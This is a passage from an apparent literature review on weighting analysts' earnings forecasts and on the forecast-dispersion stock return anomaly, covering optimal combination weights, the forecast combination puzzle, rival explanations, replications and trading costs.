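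The possible gain is large. In this example, the mean forecast has an error variance of 0.275, compared with 0.091 for the best forecast. With thousands of analysts, the best forecast would have almost no error, while the error variance of the mean would stay near 0.25.

The correction moves the mean away from the common estimate and counts every forecast equally, so an outlier gets no extra weight. Nine forecasts of $2.15 and one of $1.65 also average $2.10, so the best forecast is again $2.18, which is further from the dissenter's forecast than the consensus is. Nine forecasts of $2.00 and one of $3.00 average $2.10 as well, and the best forecast is still $2.18, whereas $2.43 would be justified if the tenth analyst were independent. In this model the other nine analysts have private signals as good as the dissenter's, and their signals, which pointed to no change, are evidence against $3.00.

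In the model, a dissenter deserves extra weight only if their signal is better. If private precisions differ, the best forecast weights each analyst in proportion to their h + s. With h at 1, an analyst with a signal precision of 3 counts twice as much as colleagues with a precision of 1. It is unclear how often analysts differ that much. Barron and colleagues list four studies from 1987 to 1991 that found no significant differences in accuracy between analysts, and a 1997 study that found some after allowing for how recent each forecast was.

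The derivation also assumes that analysts publish their honest best estimates. *Analysts' Weighting of Private and Public Information* (Chen and Jiang, 2005) found that, on average, they instead exaggerate their private information. When they do, the mean already gives less weight to the common estimate and needs less correction. This can make the consensus more accurate while making individual forecasts less accurate. In the example with ten analysts, if each put a weight of 10/11 on the private signal instead of 1/2, the mean would be the best possible forecast, but the error variance of a single forecast would rise from 0.50 to 0.83. Herding has the opposite effect because it adds weight to what everyone already knows.

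### Distance from the consensus

An investor can see how far a forecast lies from the others, but cannot directly see how independent or precise it is. That distance is a poor guide to how much weight the forecast deserves. If an analyst's errors are independent of the group's, the best weight equals the group's error variance divided by the analyst's average squared distance from the group, so the independent analysts who usually stand furthest from the group deserve the least weight. The tenth analyst in the example has an average squared distance of 2.11 and deserves a weight of 0.43. If this analyst's error variance rose from 1.2 to 12, the average squared distance would rise to 12.9 and the best weight would fall to 0.07.

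Exaggeration confuses matters further. Chen and Jiang describe a forecast as a mix of public information and the analyst's private signal. They call the weight that would minimize error h (here a share between 0 and 1, not a precision) and the weight the analyst actually uses k. If the public information has a precision of p, then

$$\text{average squared distance from consensus} = \frac{h}{p}\left(\frac{k}{h}\right)^2$$

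The fraction h/p reflects skill, and k/h reflects exaggeration or timidity. Let p be 1. If both analysts were honest, a skilled one with h at 0.5 would have an average squared distance of 0.50 and a weaker one with h at 0.2 would have 0.20, so greater distance would be a sign of skill. If both instead use a weight k of 0.4, the skilled analyst is holding back and has an average squared distance of 0.32, while the weaker one is exaggerating and has 0.80.

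An investor can correct for this by multiplying the gap between the forecast and the consensus by h/k. If the weaker analyst publishes a forecast $1.00 above the consensus, the investor should expect earnings to be only 50 cents above it. If the skilled analyst publishes the same forecast, the investor should expect earnings to be $1.25 above the consensus. But the investor has to estimate h/k for each analyst from past errors.

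Some dissenters aren't independent. *Classifying Forecasts* (Drake, Moon and Warren, 2024) used machine learning to sort analysts' forecast revisions into five types according to how the analysts seemed to use public information. "Independent" revisions have little relation to any public signal. "Contrarian" revisions are negatively related to other analysts' forecasts, so contrarians rely on their colleagues, as herders do. Adding an independent revision to the consensus was associated with about four times as much improvement in its accuracy as adding a "quant" revision, which relies mainly on company accounts. Adding a type that the consensus lacked was associated with 44% more improvement than adding another of a type it already had. These are only associations, and the labels are the researchers' own, but the results fit the arithmetic. They also fit a blind test on the forecasting site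 Estimize, where forecasters produced a better consensus when they could not see one another's numbers.

### The forecast combination puzzle

The idea of choosing weights to minimize error goes back to Bates and Granger, who published it in 1969. Simple averages were already known to work. Clements (2017) describes a 1963 paper by Barnard in which the average of two forecasts of airline traffic was more accurate than either. Bates and Granger let the weights differ and derived the best ones. For two unbiased forecasts with error variances σ₁² and σ₂² and a correlation of ρ, the best weight on forecast 1 is

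$$w_1 = \frac{\sigma_2^2 - \rho\,\sigma_1\sigma_2}{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_1\sigma_2}$$

The best weights in the examples with one independent analyst all come from this formula. In theory they can never do worse than equal weights, but in practice they often do. Stock and Watson named this the forecast combination puzzle in 2004, according to *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015), and it has appeared repeatedly since. *From Many Models, One* (2025), a paper on forecasting the economy, still describes simple averaging as often the best method in practice.

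The usual explanation is that the variances and correlations are unknown. They have to be estimated from past errors, and estimates from a short history can be worse than not estimating at all. According to Elliott and Liao (2025), in *Combining Forecasts*, estimating weights for m forecasters from T past periods raises the error variance above its best possible value by a proportion of about (m − 1)/T, even when conditions favor estimation.

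With one independent analyst among ten, the best possible error variance is 0.52. Estimating ten weights from twelve quarters adds 0.52 × 9/12, or 0.39, and the total of 0.91 is worse than the 0.75 from equal weights. By this formula, estimated weights do better than equal weights only after about 20 quarters, which means five years of forecasts from the same ten people. The true threshold is later, because the formula is an approximation for long histories and understates the added error over short ones. Twelve quarters is a realistic history. *Optimizing Forecast Combination Weights Using Exponentially Weighted Hit and Win Rate Losses* (van Eijk and Ghosh, 2025) uses twelve-quarter windows to weight analysts' revenue forecasts for 23 large technology companies, and includes only analysts who forecast in at least 90% of the quarters. Two of its methods fill the remaining gaps with the average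 forecast for that quarter, so a dissenter who misses a quarter is treated as having agreed with the average.

Estimating the weights adds much less error if the investor already knows that nine of the analysts think alike. There is then only one weight to estimate, which adds just 0.04 under the formula, for a total of 0.56. It therefore matters a great deal whether the investor has a reason to expect independence, such as a different source of data, before looking at the track record.

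Correlations are particularly hard to estimate. Suppose the tenth analyst's errors have correlated 0.8 with the group's over twelve quarters. The usual 95% confidence interval for the true correlation runs from about 0.42 to 0.94. Even if the investor knew both error variances exactly, the best weight on the tenth analyst could be anywhere from 0.38 to −0.51.

*The forecast combination puzzle* (Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues, 2016) shows that estimating the weight on one of two forecasts raises the error variance by the variance of that estimate times the variance of the gap between the forecasts. This assumes that errors in the weight are unrelated to the current forecasts; otherwise the combined forecast can also be biased. In the example with one independent analyst, estimated weights do better than equal weights until the standard error of the weight exceeds 0.33. With two independent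 analysts whose error variances are 1 and 1.2, the best weights are 0.55 and 0.45. These lower the error variance only from 0.550 to 0.545, and a standard error of 0.05 in the weight is enough to cancel the gain. Adjusting weights for small differences in accuracy is therefore seldom worthwhile. The case for reweighting is much stronger when most of the forecasters share an error and one does not.

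The standard advice does not account for that case. Claeskens and colleagues quote Smith and Wallis (2009), who concluded that people who estimate weights should ignore covariances and weight each forecaster by the inverse of past squared error. That is sensible when the estimated covariances are mostly noise. In the example, however, it would give the independent analyst a weight of 0.085, less than the consensus does, because this analyst is slightly less accurate than the others and the method ignores covariances, which are the reason to give the analyst more weight.

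Elliott and Liao compared averaging with estimated weights using the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a quarterly survey of US economic forecasts, from 1968 to 2019. They tested all 6,648 groups of three forecasters who had predicted real GDP in more than 40 of the same periods. Out of sample, averaging did better than estimated weights in about half of the groups. The forecasters' errors had similar variances and high positive correlations. When Elliott and Liao simulated groups of four to eight forecasters with equal variances and positive correlations, perfect weights usually improved on the average by less than 5%. For seven forecasters and 100 past periods, nearly all the gains from perfect weights were smaller than the expected loss of accuracy from estimating them.

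They also worked out that averaging does worst when some forecasters have independent errors and the rest are near copies of one another, a situation rather like the example. The best weights then drop the copies and average the others. So they suggest searching for the best subset of forecasters and averaging their forecasts, which involves fewer choices than choosing a weight for every forecaster.

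*On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* also mentions other possible explanations, such as changes in the economy that make old weights obsolete and forecasts so weak that the best weights are nearly equal. *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) shows that the standard tests of forecast accuracy can hardly tell one set of weights from another, so optimal weights may have done no worse than equal weights in some studies that reported they did. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of more than 50 years of research, notes that estimation error can explain the puzzle only if the gains from perfect weights are fairly small. The evidence is consistent with most groups of forecasters offering little to gain and a few offering a lot.

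*Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026) leaves the weights alone and instead adds a fraction of the last combined forecast's error to the next combined forecast. In tests on US professional forecasters, this worked about as well as an estimated correction and often restored the advantage of optimal weights over the average. The paper does not test company earnings, but about three-quarters of large US companies beat the consensus earnings forecast, which is the kind of persistent error the method is meant to correct.

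For stock analysts the evidence is mixed. Drake and colleagues found that individual accuracy hardly persists, and that the pairing of analyst and company explained only 5.6% of the variation in accuracy rankings. Analysts also switch between types of forecast, so a record of independent thinking doesn't guarantee more of it. But Butler, Markov and Kraft (2007), in *On the Weighting of Individual Analyst Forecasts in the Consensus*, beat the equal-weighted consensus by weighting forecasts according to their age, the broker's size and the analyst's experience. Investors can observe those traits without a long record for each analyst, which avoids much of the estimation problem. However, this method gives more weight to recent forecasts and experienced analysts whether or not they dissent.

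### What the share price already reflects

Even a more accurate earnings forecast may not make money. Suppose a stock always trades at 20 times the earnings investors expect, the consensus is $2.10, and the better forecast of $2.18 turns out to be right. The price will then be $43.60 after the announcement. An investor's gain depends on what other investors expected beforehand:

| Earnings investors expected | Price before | Price after | Return |
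|---|---|---|---|
| $2.10 | $42.00 | $43.60 | +3.8% |
| $2.18 | $43.60 | $43.60 | 0% |
| $2.25 | $45.00 | $43.60 | −3.1% |

The consensus is $2.10 in every row. If investors expected $2.25, someone who bought because the better forecast was above the consensus would lose money despite being right about earnings. The correction by Kim and colleagues requires only public information, so it would be surprising if no large fund had tried it.

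Researchers disagree about how much investors already allow for predictable errors in analysts' forecasts. Hughes, Liu and Su (2008) predicted the errors from public data and sorted stocks by the predicted error. They found no abnormal returns and concluded that prices already reflected the predictable part. In *A New Approach to Predicting Analyst Forecast Errors*, So (2012) argues that their method gave biased predictions, because it regressed past errors on company characteristics and left out analysts' private information and incentives, which also affect the errors. So's alternative was to forecast earnings directly from characteristics such as past earnings, book value, dividends and share price, and compare the result with the consensus. Buying the fifth of stocks whose forecasts from this method exceeded the consensus by most and selling the fifth at the other end earned 5.8% a year.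 The same strategy earned 9.4% among companies whose share prices react strongly to earnings news.

Later evidence falls between the two. van Binsbergen, Han and Lopez-Lira (2022), in *Man vs. Machine Learning*, found that stocks had lower later returns when analysts' forecasts were high relative to an unbiased machine forecast, which supports So. Ham (2024), in *Topics in Financial Forecasting Through Machine Learning*, compared 3,024 machine learning models on data from 1990 to 2020. Where the best machine forecast differed from analysts' forecasts, investors' expectations mostly matched the machine forecast, especially for companies with more sophisticated investors. A later version of that study, *Expectations Matter*, concludes that prices correct most but not all of analysts' predictable bias, with delays of up to nine months. These studies correct errors that analysts share rather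 than giving extra weight to dissenters, so they show that a better forecast can sometimes be profitable, but not that dissent produces one.

A dissenting forecast can also be profitable to follow even when it is less accurate than the consensus. Van Eijk and Ghosh distinguish a "win", when a forecast is closer to the result than the consensus, from a "hit", when the forecast and the result fall on the same side of the consensus. Every win is a hit, but a hit need not be a win. If the consensus is $2.10, a dissenter forecasts $2.50 and the company reports $2.15, the forecast is a hit but not a win, because it missed by 35 cents and the consensus by only 5. The result would still have been good news for an investor who bought because the dissenter was above the consensus, provided the price reflected the consensus.

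## Sorting stocks by forecast dispersion: the 2002 finding and its rival explanations

Whether a dissenting analyst deserves extra weight depends on that analyst's record, which takes years to build up. The market disagreement hypothesis is easier to test. In a 2002 *Journal of Finance* study, Diether and colleagues tested it on US stocks from February 1983 to December 2000. By 2015, more than 30 articles in leading finance and accounting journals had used the same measure, according to Cen, Wei and Yang's *Disagreement, Underreaction, and Stock Returns*. Most researchers accept the basic pattern in those years but disagree about its cause.

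### The original result

Diether and colleagues formed their five dispersion groups afresh each month. The average monthly returns, in percent, were:

| Dispersion group | All stocks | Smallest fifth of companies | Largest fifth of companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 1.48 | 1.52 | 1.48 |
| Second | 1.36 | 1.12 | 1.35 |
| Third | 1.23 | 0.99 | 1.36 |
| Fourth | 1.12 | 0.76 | 1.33 |
| Highest | 0.69 | 0.14 | 1.20 |
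| Lowest minus highest | 0.79 | 1.37 | 0.29 |

The gap of 0.79 percentage points a month comes to 9.48% a year. Its t-statistic (the estimate divided by its standard error) is 2.88, and researchers usually treat anything above about 2 as unlikely to be chance. Most of the gap comes from the short side, since the third group beat the highest-dispersion group by 0.54 points, or 68.4% of the total. An investor could therefore have gained most of the benefit just by avoiding the most disputed stocks. That fits Miller's argument that disagreement makes some stocks overpriced but agreement does not make others underpriced.

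The gap was 16.4% a year among the smallest fifth of companies and statistically insignificant in the two largest fifths. A company needed two analysts to qualify, so the sample left out many of the smallest companies. In January 1983, only 4.1% of those in the smallest tenth by New York Stock Exchange breakpoints qualified. When Diether and colleagues used those breakpoints to form ten size groups, they found significant gaps in the fifth to the ninth and concluded that the effect reaches fairly large companies. But the stock counts for this test look wrong, because Diether and colleagues report an average of 189 stocks in each of the top group's five portfolios, while only 152 companies in that whole group qualified in January 1983.

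The effect was also stronger among stocks that had done badly over the past year. Among small losers, the third with the lowest dispersion beat the third with the highest by 0.82 percentage points a month, or 9.84% a year. Among small winners the gap was an insignificant 0.23 points, and among large winners the highest-dispersion third did slightly better.

Standard risk factors do not account for the result. After allowing for the market, company size and value, the highest-dispersion group still lost 0.58% a month, and adding momentum reduced the loss to 0.35%. High-dispersion companies also had more erratic earnings and more volatile share prices, and their shares moved more with the market. If investors demanded higher returns for those risks, these stocks should have earned more than the others.

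The signal fades quickly. When Diether and colleagues waited more than five months between measuring dispersion and buying, the return gap between low- and high-dispersion stocks was no longer significant, even among the smallest companies.

The return gap between low- and high-dispersion stocks seemed to shrink over time, from 1.16 percentage points a month in 1983–1991 to 0.41 in 1992–2000, when it was significant only among the smallest fifth of stocks. Diether and colleagues suggest that it shrank because short selling had become cheaper and information easier to get. They may be right, but the decline itself is uncertain. The later figure has a standard error of almost 0.5, and the difference between the two periods has a t-statistic of only about 1.4.

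### How rounding could have faked it

The rounding error in the usual I/B/E/S files biases results toward the hypothesis, because it erases disagreement at companies whose shares later did well. If later splits turn each share into 100, the five forecasts from $1.90 to $2.10 all round to 2 cents, and dispersion falls from 0.04 to zero. Multiplying by 100 doesn't restore the differences, because every forecast becomes $2.00.

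How much disagreement is lost depends on the number of splits. A single ten-for-one split would turn the same forecasts into 19 to 21 cents, so some of the disagreement would remain. Doukas and colleagues, who used records with four decimal places, found only three companies whose splits multiplied the number of shares by more than 100. But smaller splits also erase disagreement when earnings per share are low, as they are for many small companies. Diether and colleagues avoided the error, so it does not explain their 9.48% result, but it does cast doubt on earlier studies of dispersion that used the standard files.

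### Debt and default

In Johnson's option model, dispersion lowers returns only at companies with debt. To test this, he regressed monthly returns from 1983 to 2001 on a company's percentile rank by dispersion, its debt as a share of debt plus the market value of its equity, and the product of the two. The coefficient on the product shows whether dispersion matters more at companies with more debt.

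With controls for size, value and momentum, the coefficient on the product was −0.0090 and significant. The coefficient on dispersion alone was −0.0004, or practically zero. Under these estimates, a stock at the 90th percentile of dispersion earns less per month than one at the 10th by the following amounts:

| Debt as a share of the total | Shortfall, percentage points a month |
|---|---|
| None | 0.03 |
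| 25% | 0.21 |
| 50% | 0.39 |
| 75% | 0.57 |

This is good evidence that debt matters, and Miller's argument gives no obvious reason why it should. But without the controls, and with dispersion scaled by the mean forecast as in Diether and colleagues, the coefficient on the product is half as large and statistically insignificant.

The timing of the losses suggests that debt may also matter for reasons unrelated to options. In earlier work that Diether and colleagues describe, Scherbina found that between 11% and 33% of the return gap among smaller stocks arose in the three days around quarterly earnings announcements, which make up about 5% of trading days. This clustering fits Miller's argument better than Johnson's model.

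Avramov, Chordia and colleagues (2009), in *Dispersion in Analysts' Earnings Forecasts and Credit Rating*, proposed default risk as the explanation. They studied companies rated by Standard & Poor's and found that the profits from a dispersion strategy came from a few of the worst-rated ones. The profits were significant only in periods when credit quality was worsening, when the weakest companies' share prices fell sharply and analysts' forecasts spread apart. Once they adjusted dispersion or returns for credit risk, the relation between the two disappeared. They report that neither short-sale constraints nor debt explained their results.

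Their account fits the original study, in which Diether and colleagues found that dispersion was higher at companies with more debt, poor recent returns and low share prices relative to book value, a combination that suggests a company in trouble. However, companies with credit ratings have usually issued public debt, so the rated sample leaves out many of the small companies where the original effect was largest.

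A more basic problem is that these stocks had low returns, whereas default risk should raise returns if investors demand compensation for bearing it. The credit result therefore helps locate the losses more than it explains them. Investors may have been too slow to accept that weak companies were failing, which would also be overpricing.

### The costs of trading and selling short

Trading costs may prevent investors from profiting from the return gap. Sadka and Scherbina (2007), in *Analyst Disagreement, Mispricing, and Liquidity*, found that high-dispersion stocks are expensive to trade. The less liquid ones were more overpriced, and prices corrected faster when liquidity improved across the market. In this account, trading costs don't cause the overpricing but allow it to persist.

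If a quarter of the stocks on each side of the long-short portfolio change every month, an investor with $100 on each side replaces $50 of stock a month. By this rough calculation, trading costs would cancel the gap of 0.79 points a month if selling one stock and buying another cost about 1.6% of the amount replaced. If borrowing the shares costs 3% a year, or 0.25 points a month, the break-even trading cost falls to about 1.1%. Costs of that size are quite possible for small companies, especially in the 1980s, but much less likely for large ones.

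Miller's explanation also implies that the effect should be stronger where short selling is harder, but the evidence for this is mixed. Diether and colleagues report that Scherbina still found a gap of 0.48 percentage points a month, significant only at the 10% level, among companies in the S&P 500, whose shares are generally cheap to borrow. If short-sale constraints fully explained the effect, there should have been almost no gap.

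Doukas and colleagues tested the same prediction more broadly. They sorted companies once a year, at the end of June, and followed their returns for the next twelve months, from 1983 to 2001. High-dispersion stocks earned 0.41 points a month less than low-dispersion ones, about half the original gap, which they attribute partly to the less frequent sorting. They then split the sample by several rough indicators of how hard a stock is to short:

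| Indicator | Gap where shorting should be hardest | Gap where it should be easiest |
|---|---|---|
| Company size | −0.40 (smallest) | −0.43 (largest) |
| Shares held by institutions, which do most of the lending | −0.32 (fewest) | +0.13 (most) |
| Share of the company already sold short | +0.32 (most) | −0.49 (least) |

The figures are the monthly return of high-dispersion stocks minus that of low-dispersion stocks, in percentage points. If Miller's hypothesis is right, the middle column should be more negative than the last. This is true only for institutional ownership, and the difference is not statistically significant.

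Short interest, the indicator in the last row, is a poor one. Doukas and colleagues read heavy short selling as a sign that demand for share loans is pushing up the cost of borrowing. But it also means that many pessimists have borrowed shares, so their views are already in the price. Borrowing fees would be a better measure. Diether and colleagues cite three studies from 2001 that used more direct measures of short-selling costs and found that high costs can lead to lower later returns.

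### Analysts who stay silent

Pessimists can also be missing from the forecasts themselves, because an analyst who publishes a low estimate can lose business for their employer and lose access to the company's managers. In *Why the Stock Market May Underweight Bad News*, Scherbina (2002) cites a *New York Times* report that AOL stopped returning the calls of two Merrill Lynch analysts who had downgraded its shares in 2001. She also cites McNichols and O'Brien (1997), who found that analysts tended to drop companies they rated poorly, and that those companies were later less profitable than the ones analysts kept.

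Diether and colleagues work out what this does to the consensus. Suppose analysts' true estimates follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and any analyst more than k standard deviations below the mean keeps quiet. The mean of the published forecasts is then too high by

$$\text{bias} = \sigma\,\frac{\phi(k)}{\Phi(k)}$$

where φ is the height of the standard normal curve at k and Φ is the share of the distribution below k. If k is 1, about 16% of the analysts stay silent and the bias is 0.29σ. For a company with true mean estimate of $2.00 and σ of 10 cents, the consensus is about 3 cents too high. With σ of 40 cents it is almost 12 cents too high. If investors pay 20 times the consensus, the first stock is overpriced by 1.4% and the second by almost 6%.

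The data are consistent with the direction of this argument. Diether and colleagues found that, for every extra 10 cents in the standard deviation of quarterly forecasts, the consensus overestimated earnings by another 7 cents. That slope is probably too steep for silence to be the only cause. If estimates are normally distributed, about three in ten analysts covering each company would have to keep quiet to produce it. Dispersion also explained only 4.5% of the variation in forecast errors.

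Scherbina tracked annual forecasts over the last twelve months of each company's financial year. Analysts started out most optimistic about high-dispersion companies and then cut those forecasts the most. Her sharper test relies on analysts having more reason to keep quiet about some companies than others. Dispersion therefore goes with a large bias at some companies and a small one at others. It predicted poor returns around earnings announcements only to the extent that it predicted the bias. This makes analysts' silence a strong explanation for the losses at announcements, though those losses are only part of the total.

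Investors who know that the consensus is inflated could sell the stock until the price was right. Scherbina's explanation, that pessimistic analysts stay silent, therefore still needs Miller's argument that something keeps pessimists from selling. She found that the return gap was insignificant among stocks that people trade more heavily as dispersion rises, where pessimists can presumably sell, and significant among the rest.

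### The denominator and slow reactions to bad news

Dispersion is the standard deviation of analysts' forecasts divided by their mean, so it can rise because the forecasts spread apart or because the mean falls. Suppose analysts cut their mean forecast from $2.00 to $1.00 and the standard deviation stays at 20 cents. Dispersion doubles from 0.10 to 0.20, although analysts disagree as much as before. Share prices tend to keep drifting down after analysts cut their forecasts, apparently because investors react too slowly. Sorting by dispersion might therefore pick out stocks with recent bad news.

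Diether and colleagues anticipated part of this problem. When they put the standard deviation and the mean into a regression as separate variables, the standard deviation predicted lower returns, but the mean did not significantly predict returns. They also doubted that slow reactions were responsible, because news should spread most slowly for companies with few analysts, and high-dispersion companies had more analysts than others of their size.

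Cen and colleagues reached a different conclusion with data from 1983 to 2009. The original sort still produced a gap of 0.57 points a month. Dividing the standard deviation by book equity or total assets per share gave gaps of 0.45 and 0.50, so the effect does not depend on one particular denominator. But when they sorted by each part of the original ratio alone, the absolute mean forecast produced a gap of 0.62 points, and the standard deviation produced an insignificant 0.18.

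Neither part is ideal on its own, because both are in dollars per share and so depend on how many shares a company happens to have. Sorting by one part within groups that are similar on the other is more informative, and the results depend on company size:

| Company size | Gap from the standard deviation, mean forecast held similar | Gap from the mean forecast, standard deviation held similar |
|---|---|---|
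| Smallest third | 0.55 | 0.80 |
| Middle third | 0.12 | 0.50 |
| Largest third | −0.01 | 0.28 |

The figures are in percentage points a month, averaged over three groups. Among small companies, disagreement predicts returns even when the denominator can't be the cause. Among medium-sized companies, nearly all of the effect comes from the denominator, so the ratio is a misleading measure of disagreement for those companies.

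Cen and colleagues then measured disagreement by the change in the standard deviation of forecasts over the previous five months. This measure needs no denominator and avoids the problem of share counts. Stocks with the largest increases trailed those with the largest decreases by 0.64 percentage points a month in the smallest fifth of companies and by 0.33 in the next smallest. The gap was insignificant across the whole sample.

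Rising disagreement mattered mainly when the news was bad. Among small companies whose mean forecasts had fallen the most, those with the largest rise in disagreement did worse by 0.56 points a month. Among the other small companies, the difference was roughly half as large and insignificant. Cen and colleagues argue that investors are slow to react to bad news, so the price stays too high, more people want to sell short, and short-sale constraints start to matter. When forecasts are rising, few people want to sell short, so the constraints are irrelevant.

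Slow reaction accounts for only part of the original effect. When Cen and colleagues added the change in the mean forecast to a regression of returns on dispersion, the coefficient on dispersion shrank by about a quarter. The remaining effect of rising disagreement was modest. When forecasts were falling, a one-standard-deviation increase lowered the next month's return by 0.09 percentage points, or about 1.1% a year.

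### The opposite result

Doukas and colleagues made the most direct challenge. They accept that high-dispersion stocks earned less, but found that high-disagreement stocks earned more when they measured disagreement by 1 − ρ, which leaves out the uncertainty in dispersion. They sorted companies into five groups by this measure, which they call diversity. Monthly returns from the lowest group to the highest were 0.35%, 1.08%, 1.34%, 1.42% and 1.44%. The gap of 1.09 percentage points is larger than the one in the original study and has the opposite sign. It was positive for both small and large companies, and in every group they formed by the difficulty of short selling.

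These results look like a contradiction, but the two studies measure different things at different times. In the formulas that Doukas and colleagues take from Barron and colleagues, diversity works out as

$$1-\rho = \frac{D}{D + SE - D/N}$$

where D is the variance of the forecasts, N is the number of analysts and SE is the squared error of the mean forecast. Nobody can calculate SE until the company reports its earnings. The report normally comes out during the year over which Doukas and colleagues measure the returns.

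Two companies could have the same five forecasts, ranging from $1.90 to $2.10, with a mean of $2.00 and a variance of 0.00625. If the first reports $1.95, its diversity is 0.83, and if the second reports $1.50, its diversity is 0.02. Before the reports, nobody could have told the two apart from their forecasts. The sort puts the second company in the lowest-diversity group, and its shares have probably fallen. Forecasts were too optimistic on average in these years, so large errors were often bad news.

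Much of the pattern could therefore be hindsight. Two-thirds of the gap in returns lies between the lowest diversity group, where companies with the largest errors should be concentrated, and the next one up. Doukas and colleagues also sorted the companies that fell short of forecasts by the size of the miss. High-diversity stocks beat low-diversity ones by 1.79 percentage points a month among companies with the largest misses, but by an insignificant 0.16 points among those with the smallest.

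The same objection applies to their finding that high-dispersion stocks do better once they control for uncertainty. They measure uncertainty with the denominator in the formula above, so among companies with the same uncertainty, a higher D means a smaller SE. The high-dispersion companies are therefore the ones whose earnings came closest to the forecasts.

Doukas and colleagues acknowledge that an ideal test would use measures available in advance, but say that none exist. They also dropped the month of each earnings announcement and the months on either side, and got much the same results. This check helps only a little, because analysts usually cut their forecasts over many months before disappointing earnings, and share prices can fall throughout that time.

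So the results do not really conflict. Diether and colleagues used only what an investor could have known at the time, and found that buying low-dispersion stocks and shorting high-dispersion ones would have been profitable before costs. Doukas and colleagues found, using hindsight, that companies whose analysts had made a large shared mistake did badly. This gives investors no reason to buy disputed stocks, but Doukas and colleagues' criticism of dispersion as a measure of disagreement still stands.

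In *Divergence of opinion and equity returns under different states of earnings expectations* (2006), the same three researchers, Doukas, Kim and Pantzalis, tested a version that investors could use. They used ordinary dispersion and divided stocks by whether analysts' forecasts were optimistic or pessimistic, based on a measure available in advance. High-dispersion stocks earned more than low-dispersion ones when forecasts were optimistic, and less when they were pessimistic. They suggest that investors dislike ambiguity and trust analysts who agree, and so pay too much for companies that every analyst likes and too little for those that every analyst dislikes.

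That explanation is speculative, but half of the result matches the other evidence. Diether and colleagues found the largest gap among stocks that had already fallen, and Cen and colleagues found that rising disagreement mattered when analysts were cutting their forecasts. In all three studies, disagreement was a warning mainly about companies already doing badly.

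## Whether the dispersion effect has lasted, and where else it appears

Most of the evidence on the dispersion effect comes from US stocks before 2001. Diether and colleagues found a smaller gap in the second half of their sample than in the first. Researchers can still reproduce the original result, but it nearly disappears among large companies. After 2000, high-dispersion US stocks seem to have earned no less than other stocks, although stocks that are expensive to borrow did earn less.

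### Replicating the original result

Chen and Zimmermann (2021), in *Open Source Cross-Sectional Asset Pricing*, wrote their own code to rebuild 319 company characteristics from the descriptions in the original papers. Those papers gave clear evidence that 161 of the characteristics predict returns, and 158 of the 161 did so again, with t-statistics above 1.96. Forecast dispersion was one of the 158. Low-dispersion stocks beat high-dispersion stocks by 0.65 percentage points a month from 1976 to 2000, with a t-statistic of 3.05. Chen and Zimmermann tested each signal over the original paper's period, so their result confirms the 2002 calculation but isn't evidence about later years.

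Hou, Xue and Zhang (2020), in *Replicating Anomalies*, reached a much harsher verdict. They tested 452 signals and found that 65% had t-statistics below 1.96. With a threshold of 2.78, which allows for the many signals researchers have tried, 82% failed. Forecast dispersion is among the well-known signals that did not pass. To reduce the influence of tiny companies, they weighted each stock by its market value and set the boundaries between groups using only companies on the New York Stock Exchange, which tend to be larger.

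Chen and Zimmermann object that the 452 signals come from only 240 characteristics, many of which Hou and colleagues tested several times with different holding periods. Only 118 of the 240 originally had clear evidence behind them, and 117 of those passed in Chen and Zimmermann's own tests. This is a fair defense of the original papers, but it doesn't show investors whether a signal works among companies large enough to trade.

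Both projects can be right about dispersion. Chen and Zimmermann found that weighting by market value lowers the average signal's return by about 30%. If the dispersion gap shrank by the same proportion, it would fall to about 0.45 points a month, and its t-statistic would be about 2.1 if the standard error stayed the same. The true drop is probably larger, because the original gap was only 0.29 points among the largest fifth of companies, which make up most of the market's value.

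### After 2000

The most recent figures come from a study of something else. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Price Charts Rhyme*, predict returns from the shapes of price charts. To see where their method works best, they sorted US stocks each week by forecast dispersion, and separately by the fee for borrowing the shares. Within each group they then sorted the stocks again by the chart signal. Averaging across the chart groups gives a rough return for dispersion alone and for the fee alone, in percent a year:

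| Group | Sorted by forecast dispersion, 2001–2025 | Sorted by borrowing fee, 2008–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 11 | 13 |
| Second | 11 | 14 |
| Third | 12 | 14 |
| Fourth | 13 | 14 |
| Highest | 15 | 4 |

High-dispersion stocks earned about 3 points a year more than low-dispersion ones, the opposite of the original result. The two results aren't directly comparable, because Diether and colleagues left out stocks priced below $5, while these averages include them and weight all stocks equally. The measured returns of very cheap stocks tend to be too high because their recorded prices bounce between buyers' bids and sellers' asking prices. High-dispersion stocks also move more with the market, so they should have earned more when it rose, and their alpha could still be negative. Even so, an investor who avoided high-dispersion stocks after 2000 probably gained little in raw returns.

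The fee column fits Miller's argument much better. Returns are almost the same across the first four groups, then drop by about 10 points in the group most expensive to borrow. In the model by Daniel and colleagues, a fee appears only when disagreement has used up the supply of cheap share loans. The fee therefore reflects both conditions Miller's argument needs, whereas dispersion reflects at most one.

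Older evidence also suggests that disagreement matters most when shares are hard to borrow, as they usually are when a stock has few institutional owners. Nagel (2005) compared disputed stocks that had few institutional owners for the company's size with those that had many. In Chen and Zimmermann's reproduction, the stocks with few institutional owners earned 0.62 percentage points a month less from 1980 to 2003, with a t-statistic of 2.60.

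Dispersion may also be an indirect way of identifying unprofitable companies. *What drives the dispersion anomaly* examines a long-short portfolio that earns an alpha of 0.61% a month (t-statistic 4.48) after allowing for the market, company size, value and momentum. The alpha fell to a statistically insignificant 0.07% after allowing instead for the market and the tendency of profitable companies to earn higher stock returns. Other sets of factors that include profitability gave similar results.

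A link with profitability is plausible because dividing by the mean forecast inflates dispersion at companies that barely make a profit. An investor who already favors profitable companies would gain little by also avoiding high dispersion. The result doesn't explain why unprofitable companies' stocks have lower returns, and overpricing by optimists remains one possible reason.

### Trading and borrowing costs

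Chen and Zimmermann measure returns before trading costs and warn that their results do not show whether investors could have earned those returns. Returns from the signals generally fall after publication, although most remain positive. Chen and Velikov (2019) found that the gap between buying and selling prices eliminates most of the remaining return.

Short sellers also pay a fee to borrow shares. The gap of 0.65 points a month in Chen and Zimmermann's reproduction comes to 7.8% a year. Among the smallest fifth of companies in the original study, the gap was 16.4% a year. If it had stayed there, a short seller paying the average fee that Daniel and colleagues report for very small companies would have gained about 14 points a year at the 2010 fee of about 2.5%, but lost about 14 at the 2023 fee of over 30%. The size groups in the two studies do not match exactly, but the dispersion effect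 was strongest among the kind of company that has become most expensive to short.

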